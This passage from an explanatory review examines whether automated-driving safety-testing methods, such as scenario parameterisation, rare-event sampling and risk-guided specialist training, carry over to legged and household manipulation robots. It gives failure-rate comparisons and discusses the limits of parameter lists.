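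The standard is less helpful for setting numerical risk limits. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for suggesting that developers break down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into limits they can verify for each component, with only vague guidance on how to do it. The breakdown would be even harder for a VLA, because one network does the work of several components.

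### Six assumptions

Tests of automated driving generally rely on a bounded domain, few parameters, clear failures, known frequencies, an adequate simulator and short episodes. Roads don't fully meet all six conditions, but they come closer than homes do.

| Assumption | Legged balance | Factory manipulation | Household manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Holds for stated speeds, slopes and pushes | Holds in a fixed cell | Fails for a general-purpose robot |
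| Few parameters | Mostly holds | Holds for a few known parts | Fails, except for one narrow task |
| Clear failure | Holds for falls | Mostly holds, though damage can be hard to see | Holds only where someone has written rules for the task |
| Known frequencies | Fails for pushes and trips | Mostly holds where the cell keeps logs, except for rare events | Fails |
| Adequate simulator | Often good enough to find falls | Depends on how much contact the task involves | Weak for clutter, cloth and liquids |
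| Short episodes | Holds | Holds for single picks | Fails for most chores |

A walking robot's domain can be as simple as a range of speeds. Weng and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not fall while walking steadily on flat ground at 0 to 1 m/s. A robot sold to do any chore in any home is closer to a car that can drive anywhere, which the industry calls Level 5. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that ISO's format for describing domains does not require one for Level 5 because the domain would be unlimited. A tester then has no bounded domain to cover systematically. A manufacturer could instead sell a robot that only loads dishwashers in well-lit kitchens, but it would still have to specify the minimum light level.

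Driving scenarios need few parameters largely because a car's task is to avoid other objects. A truck can therefore be modelled as a box with a position and a speed. Pasch and colleagues' example configuration uses obstacles of unspecified type, 80 cm wide and 1 m tall. If a robot has to pick up an object, the scenario also needs the object's correct shape, mass, friction and contents. Solving for one object at a time, as Corso and colleagues did with vehicles, would work badly in a cluttered cupboard, where pulling out a plate can topple the glass leaning on it.

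Manipulation is simpler than driving in one respect, because on most tables nothing moves until the robot does. *ReGen* (2025) generates simulations for both, and its manipulation scenarios needed simpler constraints than its driving ones because they had no moving actors. This advantage would disappear in a kitchen where a child or a cat was moving around.

A search can be hard even when there are few parameters. Weng and colleagues describe a legged robot that withstood repeated pushes in at least 100 trials when stepping in place, walking backwards at 0.2 m/s or walking forwards at 0.4 m/s. When walking forwards at 0.2 m/s, it fell in two of five trials. A tester who checked only the other three speeds would have wrongly concluded that the robot was safe.

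Even on roads, failure is harder to define than a collision count suggests. A panel at an automotive engineering congress, summarised in *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), noted that a car may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. An oracle that checked only traffic rules would count that as a failure. For household tasks, *SafeStage* (2026) shows that automatic checks can work when each task has its own written safety requirement. In 240 simulated rollouts, human reviewers agreed with 95.8% of the violations the checks flagged, and the checks caught 98.8% of the violations the reviewers saw.

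Driving researchers sometimes guess frequencies too. Corso and colleagues had no traffic data for their left turn, so they gave each approaching vehicle a 1 in 1,000 chance of slowing sharply at each 0.18-second step, or about once every three minutes of driving. Anyone with a camera at a junction could check and correct this figure. The manufacturer of a walking robot can log the speeds that users command but would have to guess how often people bump into it, and for robots in homes the whole nominal distribution is missing.

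A traffic simulator can stop once two vehicles touch, because the test has already failed. A robot manipulates objects by touching them, so its simulator also has to predict what happens after contact. The Clutter task in *MANIGUARD*, described earlier, shows how badly those predictions can fail. Balance also depends on contact, but mostly between a floor and feet whose properties are known.

Driving episodes are short. In the collision that Corso and colleagues illustrate, the cars hit each other 1.8 seconds into the simulation. Clearing a table takes minutes, and a failure can appear long after its cause, as when a badly stacked bowl falls only after the robot has added three more. Importance weights also vary more over long episodes. A tester can split the task into steps and test each one separately, but each step's starting scene depends on how the policy left the previous one. The tester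 therefore has to sample starting scenes from the policy's own rollouts, and sample them again whenever the policy changes.

### A driving method applied to robots

Shuo Feng, who led the adversarial traffic tests, has since worked with colleagues at Tsinghua University to apply a driving method to robots. The method addresses the problem described in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), which is that dangerous events are rare and the space of possible events has many variables. As a policy improves, random testing produces fewer failures to learn from.

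Feng, Zhu and colleagues published the driving version, called dense learning, in 2026. It addresses what Henry Liu, one of the researchers, calls the "seesaw problem" (University of Michigan Engineering, *Self-driving cars*, 2026). Training on one failure is often followed by another failure, as with the quadruped that became weak on its other side. The researchers therefore trained the car on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses show the car getting out of trouble, and they were about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests. At the Mcity test track, the vehicle's safety performance improved by 90%.

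He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, extended the method to legged robots and manipulation. They first run the current policy and train a small network, the risk model, to predict from the outcomes which scenarios will end in failure. Its score ranks scenarios but is not a calibrated probability. They then draw training scenarios from a pool of candidates. For the physical robot, the probability of choosing a scenario is

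q = 0.1 × p + 0.9 × (its risk score / the sum of all risk scores)

where p is its original probability in the pool. The first term ensures that every scenario can still appear. They use the chosen scenarios to train a copy of the policy, called the specialist, and resample the data in proportion to p/q so that risky scenarios do not dominate the training.

At run time, a gate compares the current risk score with a threshold. It sends risky situations to the specialist and leaves the rest to the original policy. This addresses the forgetting seen in the retraining studies, because the original policy stays unchanged.

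To test whether the risk model's choice of data matters, He and colleagues also trained policies on randomly chosen data and gave them the same kind of gate.

| Test | Numbers describing what varies | Original policy's failure rate | Random data with gate | Guided data with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadruped crossing bumps | 4 | 3.58 per 10,000 | 3.38 per 10,000 | 1.47 per 10,000 |
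| Simulated arm under outside forces | 3 | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| LIBERO | Up to 92 | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin, two simulated arms | 437 | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% |
| Physical arm placing a banana on a plate | 8 | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% |

Six rounds of guided training, with the gate at its original threshold, lowered the quadruped's failure rate to 2.43 per 10,000. Changing the threshold then reduced it to 1.47 without further training. The version trained on random data had only three rounds and different training settings, so comparing it with the guided version does not isolate the effect of the data.

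The test with outside forces gives cleaner evidence. Its specialist always controlled the arm, so the gate had no effect, and both versions used the same settings in each round. After 12 rounds each, the failure rate was 2.34% with guided data and 3.36% with random data, over 25,000 rollouts per task. Nearly all of the difference came from inserting a peg (2.91% against 4.77%) rather than stacking cubes (1.77% against 1.94%).

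On the physical arm, guided data cut the failure rate by two thirds. However, the estimate comes from 50 trials that provide about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, and a single failure in 12 trials is a rate of 8%. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage over random data with a gate is about 0 to 9.9 percentage points. The result is promising, but a few more trials could change it considerably.

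The gains are smaller on the VLA benchmarks. In LIBERO, the specialist alone failed in 2.13% of rollouts, more often than the original policy. Only the combination of the two did better than the original. The combination's advantage over random data with a gate was 0.28 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.10 to 0.67). In RoboTwin, the combined policy fixed 19 of the original's failures and introduced eight new ones. If it were no better than the original, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

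The gates for LIBERO and RoboTwin also read the scene's initial state from the simulator, which a physical robot cannot do. For the banana task, He and colleagues instead wrote a program that finds the plate and the banana by colour in the first camera image and returns eight coordinates. The program would need changes for a different object, such as a blue mug.

He and colleagues also chose the nominal distribution themselves. For the banana task, they generated 10,000 scenarios at random and treated them as equally likely, so the 3.72% applies to those arrangements of one banana and one plate, not to a real kitchen.

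### Who chooses the parameters

A supporter of the driving methods can point out that their mathematics is not specific to cars. Corso et al.'s survey of black-box validation defines the problem in terms of a system, an environment, a set of disturbances and a safety property, and includes robots, aircraft and planetary rovers among the systems it covers. Once a tester has written a scenario as a list of numbers and defined failure, an optimiser such as CMA-ES can search it whether the numbers describe trucks or cups. He et al. used the same basic procedure for a walking robot and an arm placing fruit, although they had to adapt the training to each. On this view, manipulation mainly needs the engineering effort that driving has already received.

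But most of the difficulty may lie in writing that list. In He and colleagues' tests, failures fell by 59% to 67% when three, four or eight numbers described what varied, and by 8% to 25% when a scene took up to 92 or 437 numbers. The quadruped and the arm under outside forces also had many rounds of reinforcement learning, which could explain their larger gains. The banana task's larger gain is harder to explain this way, because it used a VLA and a single round of imitation learning, as did LIBERO and RoboTwin, the two tests with smaller gains. With only five tests and so few physical trials, the link between fewer numbers and larger gains is tentative.

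Besides the length of the list, the sceptic also objects that a search cannot find a failure that depends on something the list leaves out. The eight coordinates in the banana task describe where the banana and the plate lie, but not the lighting, a second plate or a hand reaching into the scene. If the lighting stayed the same throughout the trials, the estimate would be 3.72% whether the robot worked well in a dark kitchen or failed there every time. Adding a parameter for light would help, but it would enlarge the search and require the tester to know how often each light level occurs, which is another unknown. ISO 21448 recognises gaps in the specification as a cause of hazards, but a tester cannot sample conditions that nobody has noticed are missing.

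The panel that Li and colleagues describe considered it infeasible to list every scenario in advance, for cars as well as robots. It recommended combining several kinds of evidence, including simulation, data from real operation, monitoring and fallback strategies, within clearly defined operating limits. ISO 21448 also includes guidance on activities after release. A robot manufacturer can start with one chore, add a parameter whenever a failure reveals one, and widen the operating limits later. Many household robots also have an easier fallback than a car on a motorway, since they can often put the object down and ask for help.

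That answer is convincing for a robot that only loads dishwashers, but weaker for a general-purpose robot, because every new chore brings new parameters and developers may learn of one only after a failure has scalded someone. Experience with cars has not resolved this problem for household robots. James (2026) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated cars, told a conference in June that "everyone is struggling" with how to design and evaluate safe robotaxis, household robots and similar machines.

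A team could narrow the disagreement by writing down its parameters, running the robot in homes it had not seen, and counting how many failures had a cause on the list. If 45 of 50 did, searching those parameters more efficiently would be worth the effort. If only 15 did, even a perfect search of the list would miss the causes of most failures.
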